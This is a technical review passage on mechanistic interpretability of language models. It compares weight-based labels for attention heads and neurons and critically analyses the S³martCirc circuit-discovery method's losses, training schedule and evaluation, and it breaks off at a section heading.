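Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations, including first letters, past tenses, capitals and Spanish translations. Their six models were GPT-2 xl (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-2 (2.7 billion), Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. The 15% threshold is low. The Pythia models have only 32 single-token pairs for capitals, so a head qualifies by getting five right. In Pythia 12B, 31 heads qualify for capitals, and the best gets 31 of the 32 pairs right. Still, heads rarely reach the threshold by chance. When the researchers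 replaced the OV matrices with random ones of the same mean and spread, no head qualified for any relation in five of the models. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 heads did, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

They then tested the scores causally by giving the model prompts that require the relation, such as "The capital of Chile is", and setting heads' outputs to zero at the last position. They started with the highest-scoring head and removed up to 150 heads. The table shows Pythia 12B's accuracy in percent. The control tasks require other relations.

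| Relation | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, intact | Control tasks, relation heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89 | 90 |
| Year to following year | 92 | 0 | 87 | 83 | 79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92 | 63 |
| Word to first letter | 91 | 34 | 87 | 91 | 74 |
| Noun to pronoun | 88 | 46 | 86 | 90 | 88 |
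| Copying | 100 | 68 | 100 | 95 | 88 |

Removing the capital heads destroys the model's knowledge of capitals but doesn't affect its performance on the control tasks. This is much better evidence of the heads' role than showing only that removing them does more damage than removing random heads. The drops in performance were often smaller in the Llama models, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than both the drops on control tasks and those from removing random heads.

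The experiment supports the ranking of heads more than the labels, because any head with a score above zero could be among those removed. The control tasks also don't rule out heads that raise every word associated with a country such as Chile. Such a head would score well on both "country to capital" and "country to language", for which Pythia 12B has 31 and 30 heads. Elhelo and Geva used a relation as a control only if it shared fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads, so the comparison leaves out the relations that are hardest to tell apart.

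Many heads got several labels. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the labelled heads had relations from more than one of the four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation), compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads into separate directions within their weights. It describes head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, called a "name mover" because of its copying, as also mildly avoiding repetition.

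### Heads and neurons that don't write words

All of these scores assume that the unembedding matrix can decode a component's output partway through the network. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists this as the premise of every method that projects onto the vocabulary. The assumption is least plausible in early layers, whose output mostly feeds later components.

MAPS has a second mode that needs no list of relations. It takes the 30 tokens whose embeddings grow most when multiplied by a head's OV weights, finds the top five outputs for each, and asks GPT-4o to describe any pattern. In GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o found a pattern for 60–96% of heads per layer in the middle and upper layers, but for only 20–60% in the early and last layers. Human reviewers of a sample agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time about whether a pattern existed. The method cannot express a position,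 such as the one that S-inhibition heads signal in IOI.

An alternative is to compare a component's weights with each other, which doesn't involve the vocabulary at all. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, did this for the MLP neurons of 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models use gated neurons, which take two weighted sums of the stream $x$ and multiply them:

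$$\text{output} = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

Swish is close to zero for most negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. The classes depend on the cosine between the output vector and each of the two input vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The sign of the gate's cosine does not matter, because flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ reverses it without changing the neuron's behaviour.

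| Cosine of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | Gate also aligned with output (above 0.5 in size) | Gate not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron removes some of what it detects. Conditional versions of both do this when a separate gate direction is present. For example, one enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B responds when the stream already points towards "review" as the next word, and strengthens that prediction.

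In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons fall into one of the five classes other than "orthogonal output", and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches 50%. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, conditional enrichment is the most common of the five classes in the early-middle layers, and the last few layers tend towards depletion. Two random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so cosines above 0.5 are very unlikely to occur by chance.

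Cosines very close to 1 are rare, though, so Gerstner and Schütze infer that most of these neurons add something related to what they detect. A neuron that detects "Ireland" might add "Dublin", for example. They suggest that the early-middle neurons help the model recall facts about a subject, but they have not tested this by ablation. The pattern across layers may also be specific to gated neurons, because earlier work on GPT-2, whose neurons are not gated, found the equivalent of depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers.

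### Grouping heads by the directions they use

Weights can also show which heads resemble each other. In GPT-2 small the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head's output weights can write to only 64 of them. Its query, key and value weights likewise read from 64 each. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how far two of these subspaces overlap. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the projection kernel is

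$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces, found by pairing the closest directions first. If the subspaces shared exactly 10 directions and were otherwise perpendicular, the kernel would be 10. Two random subspaces of this size average $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$.

Comparing one head's output weights with a later head's query, key or value weights shows whether the later head is well placed to read what the earlier one writes. The highest-scoring links included those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6, and from previous token heads to the keys of induction heads. Both match the IOI circuit. The links from the duplicate token and induction heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads scored low.

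To see whether heads with the same role use similar subspaces, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 10,296 pairs of heads by the overlap of weights of the same type. They used the IOI classes and added other heads that scored highly as previous token or induction heads. On average, a pair from the same class outranked another pair about 81% of the time. But same-class pairs are extremely rare (there are only 15 pairs of induction heads, for example), and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.047, meaning that roughly one pair in twenty was a correct match, averaged over the ranking. This beat the four other weight-based measures they tried, including Elhage and colleagues' composition score at 0.013. The results were lower in BLOOM-560M (0.027) and Qwen2-0.5B (0.032). The overlap contains information about roles, but not enough to sort heads into classes.

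Heads may also share a role because they handle different information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds that previous-token behaviour is spread over heads whose OV weights use non-overlapping subspaces. These heads attend to the same token but carry different information from it, so a measure of subspace overlap would separate them.

The kernel was more useful for finding heads worth examining. Head 4.7 of GPT-2 small had unusually high overlap with many earlier and later heads. When the team looked at its attention pattern, they found that each position attends mostly to itself. They labeled it an "identity head" based on the attention score, because the kernel doesn't show what a head does.

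### What a head could do and when it does it

MAPS recovered the known name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small, but it also found 25 more heads that could copy or suppress names. Elhelo and Geva suggest that these heads may be active in related tasks. Some may rarely attend to names, which their OV weights would not show.

Elhelo and Geva compared their weight-based scores with what heads do in running models. They ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output at the last word promoted the expected token. In Pythia 12B, the copying score had a correlation of 0.89 with the heads' actual output when they forced every head to attend only to that word. The correlation fell to 0.60 when the heads could attend anywhere. For capitals, it barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89.

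A neuron's class can mislead in the same way. Gerstner and Schütze describe a depletion neuron in OLMo-7B that normally pushes the residual stream away from "again". After "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate input is slightly below zero. Swish is slightly negative there, so the neuron's output changes sign and strengthens "again" instead.

The QK weights determine where a head attends. For a head in the first layer, multiplying them by the embeddings on both sides gives its attention score for any two tokens, apart from the effect of position. In later layers, attention scores also depend on the output of earlier components. An induction head relies on previous token heads, so its QK weights and the token embeddings are not enough to show what it attends to.

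## How can importance and role be learned together?

Scores based on attention patterns or weights describe a head whether or not it matters to a task, so researchers have to measure its importance separately. Zheng and colleagues aim to learn importance and role together with S³martCirc, a method that gives every node three adjustable numbers to represent both properties and trains those numbers by gradient descent.

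One argument for learning importance and role together is that they depend on each other. A node matters because of what it does, and describing what it does means saying what it contributes to the task. For example, if you know that a head copies names, you have a reason to expect it in the IOI circuit, and knowing that it belongs to that circuit lets you rule out many things it might be doing.

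Researchers usually find a circuit and then interpret it, but they can also start from a candidate algorithm and search the network for places that implement it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried both orders on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Both orders gave many incompatible explanations with perfect scores. So being able to reverse the order is no reason to expect a better answer from doing both steps together, and a joint method still has to choose between explanations that fit equally well.

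The argument is also more convincing for specific roles than for general ones. The role "copies names" suggests that a node matters for IOI, because the task requires a name. The two roles in S³martCirc are much broader, so it is less clear how knowing a node's role helps determine whether it matters.

### Two general roles

A passthrough node passes information on with little change, and a transforming node, which the paper calls a "functional node", changes the information it receives. Zheng and colleagues base this division on the idea that matrix multiplication, the core operation of a language model, mainly does these two things. The roles describe how a node processes information but not what the information is about. This loses detail, but the labels could apply to any task, and a computer can assign them.

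To show that the same roles recur, they compare the IOI circuit with one that *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) identified in GPT-2 small. The dataset contained 800 prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should complete with "WVZ", one letter at a time. The acronyms were rare, so the model was unlikely to have memorised them, and each word's capital letter was its own token. On average, the logit of the correct letter was 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong letter.

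García-Carrasco and colleagues patched heads with activations from prompts in which they had changed the current word, the earlier words or the letters already produced. They found eight heads, which do the following when the model has written "WV" and needs "Z":

- Letter movers (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4) attend from the last position to the "Z" of "Zipper" and raise the logit of "Z".
- Previous token heads (1.0, 2.2 and 4.11) carry information about the "V" of "Vibe" forward to the "Z" of "Zipper".
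- Heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10, which Zheng and colleagues call bridge heads, carry that information on to the last position, where it helps the letter movers find the right word.

The route through the bridge heads has only a small effect, because the model can get the same information from the "V" it has just written. With all other heads mean-ablated, these eight matched the full model's performance. Some of them also appear in the IOI circuit. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 are previous token heads in both circuits, while 9.9 moves names in the IOI circuit and letters in this one.

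Zheng and colleagues sort the classes as follows:

| Circuit | Passthrough | Transforming |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous token, S-inhibition | Name mover, negative name mover |
| Acronym | Previous token, bridge | Letter mover |

Zheng and colleagues' sorting of heads into transforming and passthrough is debatable. They call name movers and letter movers transforming because these heads amplify particular answers in the output, even though they are the heads best known for copying. García-Carrasco and colleagues added up the letter movers' OV weights and found that attending to a capital letter with a space before it raised the logit of the same letter without the space. Zheng and colleagues classify S-inhibition heads as passthrough, although the signal these heads write makes later heads attend away from a name. The sorting seems to depend more on how close a head is to the output than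 on how much it changes its input.

The paper's text also doesn't give roles for the duplicate token, induction or backup name mover heads. By the definition, a duplicate token head should be transforming, because it uses two occurrences of a name to produce the new information that the name is repeated.

### Scoring how much a node changes its input

In training, the labels come from a score and not from this table. Zheng and colleagues reason that a node doing real computation should change which tokens resemble each other, while a node that only passes information on should not. Let $X$ be the node's input, with one row per token, and $Y$ its output. For either matrix, they scale each row to length one and compute

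$$\mathrm{Sim}(A) = \hat{A}\hat{A}^\top \odot (\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - I)$$

The product $\hat{A}\hat{A}^\top$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens, and the second factor sets the diagonal to zero, since every token is perfectly similar to itself. The role score is the relative change in these similarities:

$$\mathrm{FI}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{Sim}(X)-\mathrm{Sim}(Y)\rVert_F}{\lVert \mathrm{Sim}(X)\rVert_F}$$

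where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Comparing similarities works even when the input and output vectors have different numbers of dimensions, as they do for attention heads.

Here are two invented heads in the same layer, reading the same three tokens:

| Pair of tokens | Input | Output of head A | Output of head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
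| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Head A changes the similarities by 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2+0^2+0.2^2}{0.8^2+0.6^2+0.5^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05}{1.25}} = 0.2$$

Head B changes the similarities by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, which gives a score of $\sqrt{1.80/1.25} = 1.2$. A score of 0 means the similarities are unchanged. A node whose outputs are perpendicular for every pair of tokens has a score of 1, because $\mathrm{Sim}(Y)$ is then zero.

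### The coefficients and their losses

Each node has three coefficients: $c_u$ for unimportant, $c_p$ for passthrough and $c_t$ for transforming. Each is between 0 and 1, and the three should add up to one. The node is a candidate for the circuit if $c_p + c_t > c_u$. During training the mask is soft, so a node can be partly present. The paper gives no formula for partial presence, but the natural choice is to scale the node's contribution by $c_p + c_t$.

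The discovery loss measures how well the model works with the unimportant nodes masked:

$$L_{\text{disc}} = \alpha\, D(P, Q) - (1-\alpha)\log Q(y), \qquad D(P, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the next-token probabilities of the full and masked models, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $y$ is the correct token. The first term contains the KL divergence $D$, which is zero when the two models' probabilities are equal. The second term is the cross-entropy, which falls as the correct token becomes more probable.

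The two terms can favour different circuits. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.7 and "John" 0.3. One circuit reproduces these probabilities exactly, while another gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1. The faithful circuit has the lower loss when $\alpha = 0.75$ (0.09 compared with 0.14), but the more accurate circuit has the lower loss when $\alpha = 0.25$ (0.12 compared with 0.27).

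The classification loss adds up a term for each candidate node:

$$L_{\text{class}} = \sum_{n \in \text{candidates}} \left[-c_{n,t}\,\mathrm{FI}_n - \frac{c_{n,p}}{\mathrm{FI}_n}\right]$$

Zheng and colleagues explain that this gives a higher $c_t$ to nodes that change the similarities a lot and a higher $c_p$ to nodes that preserve them. The published formula also implies two properties that they don't discuss.

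One is that the formula contains a fixed threshold. Hold a node's total role weight, $w = c_p + c_t$, constant and move a small amount $\delta$ from passthrough to transforming. The loss changes by

$$-\delta\left(\mathrm{FI} - \frac{1}{\mathrm{FI}}\right)$$

This is a reduction if FI is above 1 and an increase if it is below 1. The loss is therefore lower with "transforming" for every node whose FI is above 1 and with "passthrough" for every node whose FI is below 1, whatever the model or task.

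The formula also favours keeping nodes in the circuit. If a node's weight is all on the favoured role, its term in the loss is

$$-w \cdot \max\left(\mathrm{FI}, \frac{1}{\mathrm{FI}}\right)$$

The maximum is never below 1, so shifting weight from $c_u$ to $w$ always reduces the loss. The reduction per unit of weight is 1 when FI is 1, 2 when FI is 0.5 or 2, and 5 when FI is 0.2. Role information therefore changes importance, because the loss pushes a node with a clear role into the circuit more strongly than a node near the threshold, even if they matter equally to the task.

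Passthrough nodes can get the largest push because $1/\mathrm{FI}$ grows without limit as FI approaches zero, while FI cannot exceed $1 + 1/r$, where $r$ is the root-mean-square similarity between the input tokens. For the three tokens above, that limit is about 2.5. However, the classification loss includes only candidates, so it can strengthen a node already in the circuit but cannot add a new one.

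### Keeping the circuit small

A regulariser applies in both stages:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v \in \{c_u,c_p,c_t\}} |v(1-v)| + \frac{1}{2}\left|1-(c_u+c_p+c_t)\right| + (c_p+c_t)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes. The first part pushes each coefficient towards 0 or 1, the second pushes the three towards a sum of one, and the third penalises including a node. The second part matters because the classification loss falls when either role coefficient rises, so without some constraint on their sum both would keep growing.

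The appendix lists the settings for each run:

| Model and task | $\alpha$ | Regulariser weight | Warm-up epochs | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, acronym | 0.25 | 0.5 | 60 | 60 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.75 | 0.3 | 5 | 60 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, acronym | 0.75 | 1.0 | 5 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 0.25 | 1.0 | 5 | 75 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, acronym | 0.75 | 0.7 | 5 | 50 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, IOI | 0.75 | 0.9 | 10 | 50 |

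For IOI, the GPT-2 setting favours reproducing the full model's behaviour, while the Llama setting favours getting the right answer, so a node's importance doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two circuits.

The appendix gives no weight for the classification loss, so it is hard to tell how much the roles influence the circuit. The regulariser is an average over all nodes, but the classification loss is a sum. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, so with a regulariser weight of 0.5, the penalty per unit of role weight is 0.5/37,008, or about 0.000014. For a candidate node, the same unit lowers the classification loss by at least 1. If that loss has a weight of 1, the incentive to keep a candidate is more than 70,000 times the penalty, and only the discovery loss could realistically remove the node. For nodes outside the candidate set, only the penalty applies, and an optimiser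 that rescales gradients, such as Adam, could still shrink their role weights.

### One training cycle

Training starts with a warm-up that uses only the discovery loss and the regulariser, because roles assigned while the nodes' coefficients are still random would be unreliable. If the mask depends only on $c_p + c_t$, the discovery loss cannot distinguish the two roles, so they start to separate only when classification begins. After the warm-up, each iteration has one discovery step followed by $k$ classification steps. Zheng and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 2 to 10, and performance on IOI in GPT-2 levelled off at $k = 6$.

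The appendix lists 60 warm-up epochs and 60 epochs for the GPT-2 acronym run, but it is unclear whether the second figure includes the warm-up. If it does, that run never reached the classification stage.

To see what a cycle does, suppose heads A and B both finish the warm-up with coefficients of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Raising head B's role weight lowers the discovery loss at a rate of 3 per unit, compared with 0.3 for head A, so head B is ten times as important. The learning rate is 0.01, the value in the GPT-2 acronym run. The example gives the classification loss a weight of 1, leaves out the regulariser and holds FI fixed. Before each step, subtracting the average of a node's three gradients from each one keeps the node's coefficients summing to one.

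For head B, the discovery gradients for $c_u$, $c_p$ and $c_t$ are 0, −3 and −3. Subtracting their average of −2 gives 2, −1 and −1, so the step reduces $c_u$ by 0.02 and raises the other two by 0.01 each. For head A, the changes are a tenth as large.

Six classification steps follow. Head A has an FI of 0.2, so its gradients are 0, −5 and −0.2, and most of its weight moves to passthrough. Head B has an FI of 1.2, so its gradients are 0, −0.83 and −1.2. These change its weights less and favour one role less clearly.

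| Stage | A: $c_u$ / $c_p$ / $c_t$ | A: role weight | B: $c_u$ / $c_p$ / $c_t$ | B: role weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 / 0.300 / 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.400 / 0.300 / 0.300 | 0.600 |
| After discovery | 0.398 / 0.301 / 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.380 / 0.310 / 0.310 | 0.620 |
| After classification | 0.294 / 0.497 / 0.209 | 0.706 | 0.339 / 0.319 / 0.341 | 0.661 |

Head A is now more firmly in the circuit than head B because its output similarities are close to its input similarities, even though head B matters ten times as much to the task. This would be useful if nodes with very high or very low FI were more likely to belong to the circuit, but Zheng and colleagues give no direct argument that they are. Their evidence is that removing the circuits S³martCirc finds usually damages the model more than removing those found by other methods.

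Roles also affect which nodes are kept at the end. For evaluation, each node gets the label with the largest of its three coefficients. Head B is a candidate after the discovery step because its total role weight of 0.620 exceeds its $c_u$ of 0.380, but the final rule would discard it because $c_u$ is its largest single coefficient. A node with all its role weight on one role needs a total above one half to be kept, while a node split evenly between the two roles needs more than two thirds. The final rule is therefore harder to pass for heads that perform both roles, as 8.11 and 10.10 do in the acronym circuit.

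### Other ways to learn a mask

Most mask-learning methods, including Edge Pruning and IBCircuit, learn only importance and have no term for what a node does. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) put a mask on each connection between nodes. A mask of 1 keeps the connection's normal activation, a mask of 0 replaces it with the activation from a corrupted prompt, and values in between mix the two. They train the masks on KL divergence plus a sparsity penalty, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ in S³martCirc, and have scaled the method to CodeLlama-13B. IBCircuit, by Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), mixes each head's output with random noise of matching mean and variance, so it needs no corrupted prompts. It keeps the heads that tolerate the least noise.

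*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method most similar to the discovery stage. It masks whole blocks, heads and neurons, and combines KL divergence with a loss that requires the right answer to beat a wrong one by a set margin. Haider and colleagues warn that if masked nodes are set to zero or to an average, training may produce a circuit that does the task differently from how the model normally does it. To avoid this, they substitute activations from corrupted prompts. Zheng and colleagues don't specify what replaces a masked node's output, so it is unclear whether the warning applies to S³martCirc.

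A mask can also provide labels without a separate role score. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) trains a gate on each head of Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It fits the gates twice, once with a slight pressure to stay open and once with a slight pressure to close. A head that stays open both times is "facilitating", one that closes both times is "interfering", and one that follows the pressure is "irrelevant". These labels give the direction of a head's effect on the task, but not what the head computes. They also vary between training runs. On a syntax task in Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.4% were facilitating in all ten.

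Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, get closer to learning a specific function. To find the nodes in LLaMA-13B that fetch a variable's value in a simple sum, they trained a mask to select nodes with two properties. Replacing the nodes' activations with those from a prompt with a different value should change the answer accordingly, and replacing them with those from a prompt with a different operation should leave the answer unchanged. The mask selected nine heads and one MLP block out of 1,640 components. On new problems, swapping the value gave the expected answer 84% of the time, and swapping the operation left the answer correct 82% of the time.

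When Davies and colleagues trained the mask on the first property alone, it selected late MLP blocks instead, and accuracy on the operation test fell to 11%. Those blocks probably write the finished answer, which also changes when the variable does. Adding a test that separates the two functions changed which nodes the mask selected, so here a role helped determine importance. However, researchers have to guess the function in advance and write prompts that test for it, while S³martCirc can compute its role score for any node on any text.

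## Does the joint method's role score measure what it claims to?

Zheng and colleagues claim that using roles helps S³martCirc find better circuits, and that the roles it assigns are correct. They tested the first claim on three models against six other methods, and the second on four attention heads.

Both claims depend on FI, the score for how much a node changes the similarities between tokens. Nodes that score above 1 count as transforming, and those below 1 count as passthrough.

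### How much damage the circuits do

The models were GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. The tasks were IOI and predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym, with 1,000 generated prompts for each. All the IOI prompts came from one template, whereas Wang and colleagues used 15.

Every method chose from the same pool of attention heads and MLP neurons. The researchers dropped any chosen node that had no connection to the input or output and called the rest the circuit. They then masked the circuit, left the rest of the model running, and measured how far accuracy fell. The six comparison methods were:

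- activation patching
- attribution patching
- attribution patching with integrated gradients, which takes gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean activations
- IBCircuit
- Edge Pruning, adapted to remove nodes instead of connections
- random selection

The table gives average circuit sizes and changes in accuracy over three runs, with the reported spreads for the two strongest methods. The last column shows the result for whichever of the other five methods lowered accuracy the most.

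| Model and task | S³martCirc | Activation patching | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, acronym | 60 nodes, −97.5% ± 1.1 | 35 nodes, −54.7% ± 38.3 | 50 nodes, −2.0% |
| GPT-2, IOI | 76 nodes, −96.0% ± 2.9 | 39 nodes, −70.7% ± 25.9 | 48 nodes, −12.7% |
| Llama, acronym | 47 nodes, −57.3% ± 3.4 | No circuit found | 55 nodes, −2.2% |
| Llama, IOI | 35 nodes, −69.0% ± 42.4 | 13 nodes, −59.2% ± 41.9 | 48 nodes, −5.7% |
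| Qwen, acronym | 12 nodes, −100% ± 0 | 32 nodes, −100% (one run) | 32 nodes, −0.2% |
| Qwen, IOI | 16 nodes, −100% ± 0 | 12 nodes, −33% (one run) | 29 nodes, −0.5% |

Removing S³martCirc's circuit did the most damage in five cases and tied with activation patching in the sixth. However, in all four cases where it did more damage than removing an activation patching circuit, it also removed more nodes. On IOI in Llama, it removed nearly three times as many nodes and did ten points more damage. S³martCirc's clearest advantage in size was in the tied case, where its circuit had 12 nodes and activation patching's had 32.

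The large spreads come from failed runs. They appear to be standard deviations over the three runs, since the table's recurring entry, −0.17 ± 0.24, matches drops of 0, 0 and 0.5. No drop can exceed 100%, so S³martCirc's result for IOI in Llama must come from two runs of about 99% and one of about 9%. By the same arithmetic, one activation patching run on that task produced almost no drop, and the other two averaged about 88% with only 13 nodes. On GPT-2 acronyms, one activation patching run reached about 6% at most and the other two averaged about 80%, so part of S³martCirc's advantage there is that it failed less often.

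The appendix gives a single random seed for all experiments, so it is unclear what differed between the three runs. The paper also reports how far the logit of the model's original answer fell, but the spreads in that column are identical to those for accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

S³martCirc is certainly much faster than activation patching. On IOI in Qwen, it took 17 minutes, compared with 52 hours.

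### What the removal test leaves out

Masking a circuit tests whether its nodes are necessary for the task, but the discovery loss trains for something closer to sufficiency. Zheng and colleagues don't report how well their circuits perform with the rest of the model masked, which would test sufficiency.

A node can also matter to a model for reasons unrelated to the task. If the model relies on a head to produce any sensible text, masking that head would ruin the model's IOI accuracy too. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads for capital cities, they checked that the model could still handle other relations. S³martCirc's evaluation has no such control task. If S³martCirc sets masked outputs to zero, some of the damage may also come from zero ablation itself, which Wang and colleagues found to give noisy results in GPT-2 small.

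The random baseline doesn't rule this out. Neurons outnumber heads 256 to 1 in GPT-2 small, so 60 nodes drawn uniformly at random would include no heads about 79% of the time, and removing 60 of nearly 37,000 neurons is bound to do very little. The paper's text doesn't give the number of heads and neurons in S³martCirc's circuits, but if most of the 60 nodes are heads, removing them takes out a large part of the model's attention. A fairer baseline would remove as many random heads and random neurons as the circuit contains of each.

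The test can also miss important nodes. Backup heads take over when name movers are missing, so a method that found the name movers but not their backups would get little credit for finding them, even if its circuit could do the task alone.

This may be one reason several established methods look so poor here. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, scores a circuit by keeping it and patching everything else with activations from a different prompt. It repeats this at ten circuit sizes, so a method can't win by choosing a convenient size. Attribution methods and methods that learn a mask did best in those tests, but they barely affect accuracy in the S³martCirc comparison.

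Pooling heads and neurons probably hurt some of them too. Bian and colleagues designed the node version of IBCircuit for attention heads alone, and on GPT-2 small it identified the known IOI heads better than attribution patching did. When it was given neurons as well, it produced no connected circuit in GPT-2 on either task. Attribution patching does well when it ranks only heads. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compared rankings of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with the 26 in the IOI circuit, and attribution methods scored an average precision of 0.86–0.89, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking gets about 0.2.

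The results for the adapted version of Edge Pruning are the hardest to trust. Removing its circuits changed accuracy by 0.00% in all six cases, the same as removing random nodes. In Llama, the reported circuit size, spread, accuracy and logit change are identical for the two tasks, and the same is true in Qwen. Either the method picked its nodes without regard to the task or someone copied the rows. Bhaskar and colleagues used the original version, which prunes connections, to recover the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs.

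### Is it the role score that helps?

Zheng and colleagues argue that S³martCirc beats the other mask-learning methods because it uses functional roles. To find out which parts of the method matter, they changed the training schedule on GPT-2:

| Training schedule | IOI | Acronym |
|---|---|---|
| Full method (warm-up, then alternating stages) | −96% | −97.5% |
| No warm-up | −67% | −66% |
| All classification, then all discovery | −88% | −42% |
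| All discovery, then all classification | Plotted only | −4.33% |

They conclude that the two stages have to refine each other. They suggest that when discovery finishes first, it leaves too many candidates, and classification cannot pick out the important ones.

The last row is a problem for the claim that a node's role is evidence of its importance. During that final stretch of classification, nothing in the loss measures whether a node matters to the task. FI is the only guide, and removing the resulting circuit does almost no noticeable harm to the model. No run uses discovery alone, so we can't tell whether classification made a good circuit worse or failed to fix a bad one.

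Varying the number of classification steps gives better evidence that this stage contributes something. On IOI in GPT-2, the drop was 71% with two classification steps after each discovery step and about 96% with six. The method also recovered a larger share of the known IOI circuit with every increase. But the classification loss rewards every candidate for staying in the circuit, so extra steps reinforce whichever nodes discovery has already favoured. This could help even if FI contained no useful information.

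Three simple controls would separate these explanations:

- Take no classification steps at all. The smallest number in the paper is two.
- Set FI to 1 for every node. This keeps the reward for staying in the circuit but removes all the information about roles.
- Shuffle the FI values among the nodes. This keeps the same mixture of strong and weak rewards but gives them to the wrong nodes.

If the shuffled version found equally damaging circuits, the role score could not explain the method's success. The paper reports none of these controls. All three of its variants use the real FI values and differ only in when training uses them.

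Training on the right answer is another possible explanation for the joint method's advantage. On IOI in GPT-2, results were best when the KL term in the discovery loss had a weight of 0.75, and they fell sharply at a weight of 1, which removes the cross-entropy on the right answer. Zheng and colleagues say this helps explain why the other methods did worse, since those methods rely mainly on changes in the output distribution. If they are right, at least some of the advantage has nothing to do with roles.

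If the GPT-2 acronym run ended before classification began, as its listed settings allow, the −97.5% result would be a success for discovery alone.

### Comparison with circuits found by hand

Zheng and colleagues next tested whether S³martCirc could recover the IOI circuit. They limited each method to 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes and counted how many of the known heads remained in the final circuit. S³martCirc recovered a larger share than most methods, and only activation patching was comparable. The paper shows these shares in a chart but doesn't give the numbers in the text.

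They say that 100% recovery is out of reach because there are so many nodes to choose from. The number of nodes makes full recovery difficult, but a set of 50 has room for all 26 heads in the known IOI circuit, and a set of 200 could contain all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A recovery rate therefore means little unless we know how many heads the method selected. If S³martCirc's 76-node IOI circuit consisted entirely of heads, choosing them at random would recover 53% of the known circuit on average. If it had ten heads and 66 neurons, choosing the heads at random would recover only 7%.

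A low recovery rate isn't necessarily a failure, either. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers and with only some of the duplicate token and induction heads. By their counts, it has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away. A method that found exactly those 13 heads would score 50% for recovery. The smaller circuit does the task, though it is less complete, because its performance diverges from the model's when the researchers knock out more heads.

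It would also help to know whether S³martCirc picks the same nodes each time. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that changing two settings of an attribution method could produce an almost entirely different circuit. In a Llama model, the new circuit's overlap with the typical one was 0.086, where 1 means identical. The S³martCirc paper reports the variation in circuit size and damage, but not how much the circuits overlap between runs.

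### Four heads with known roles

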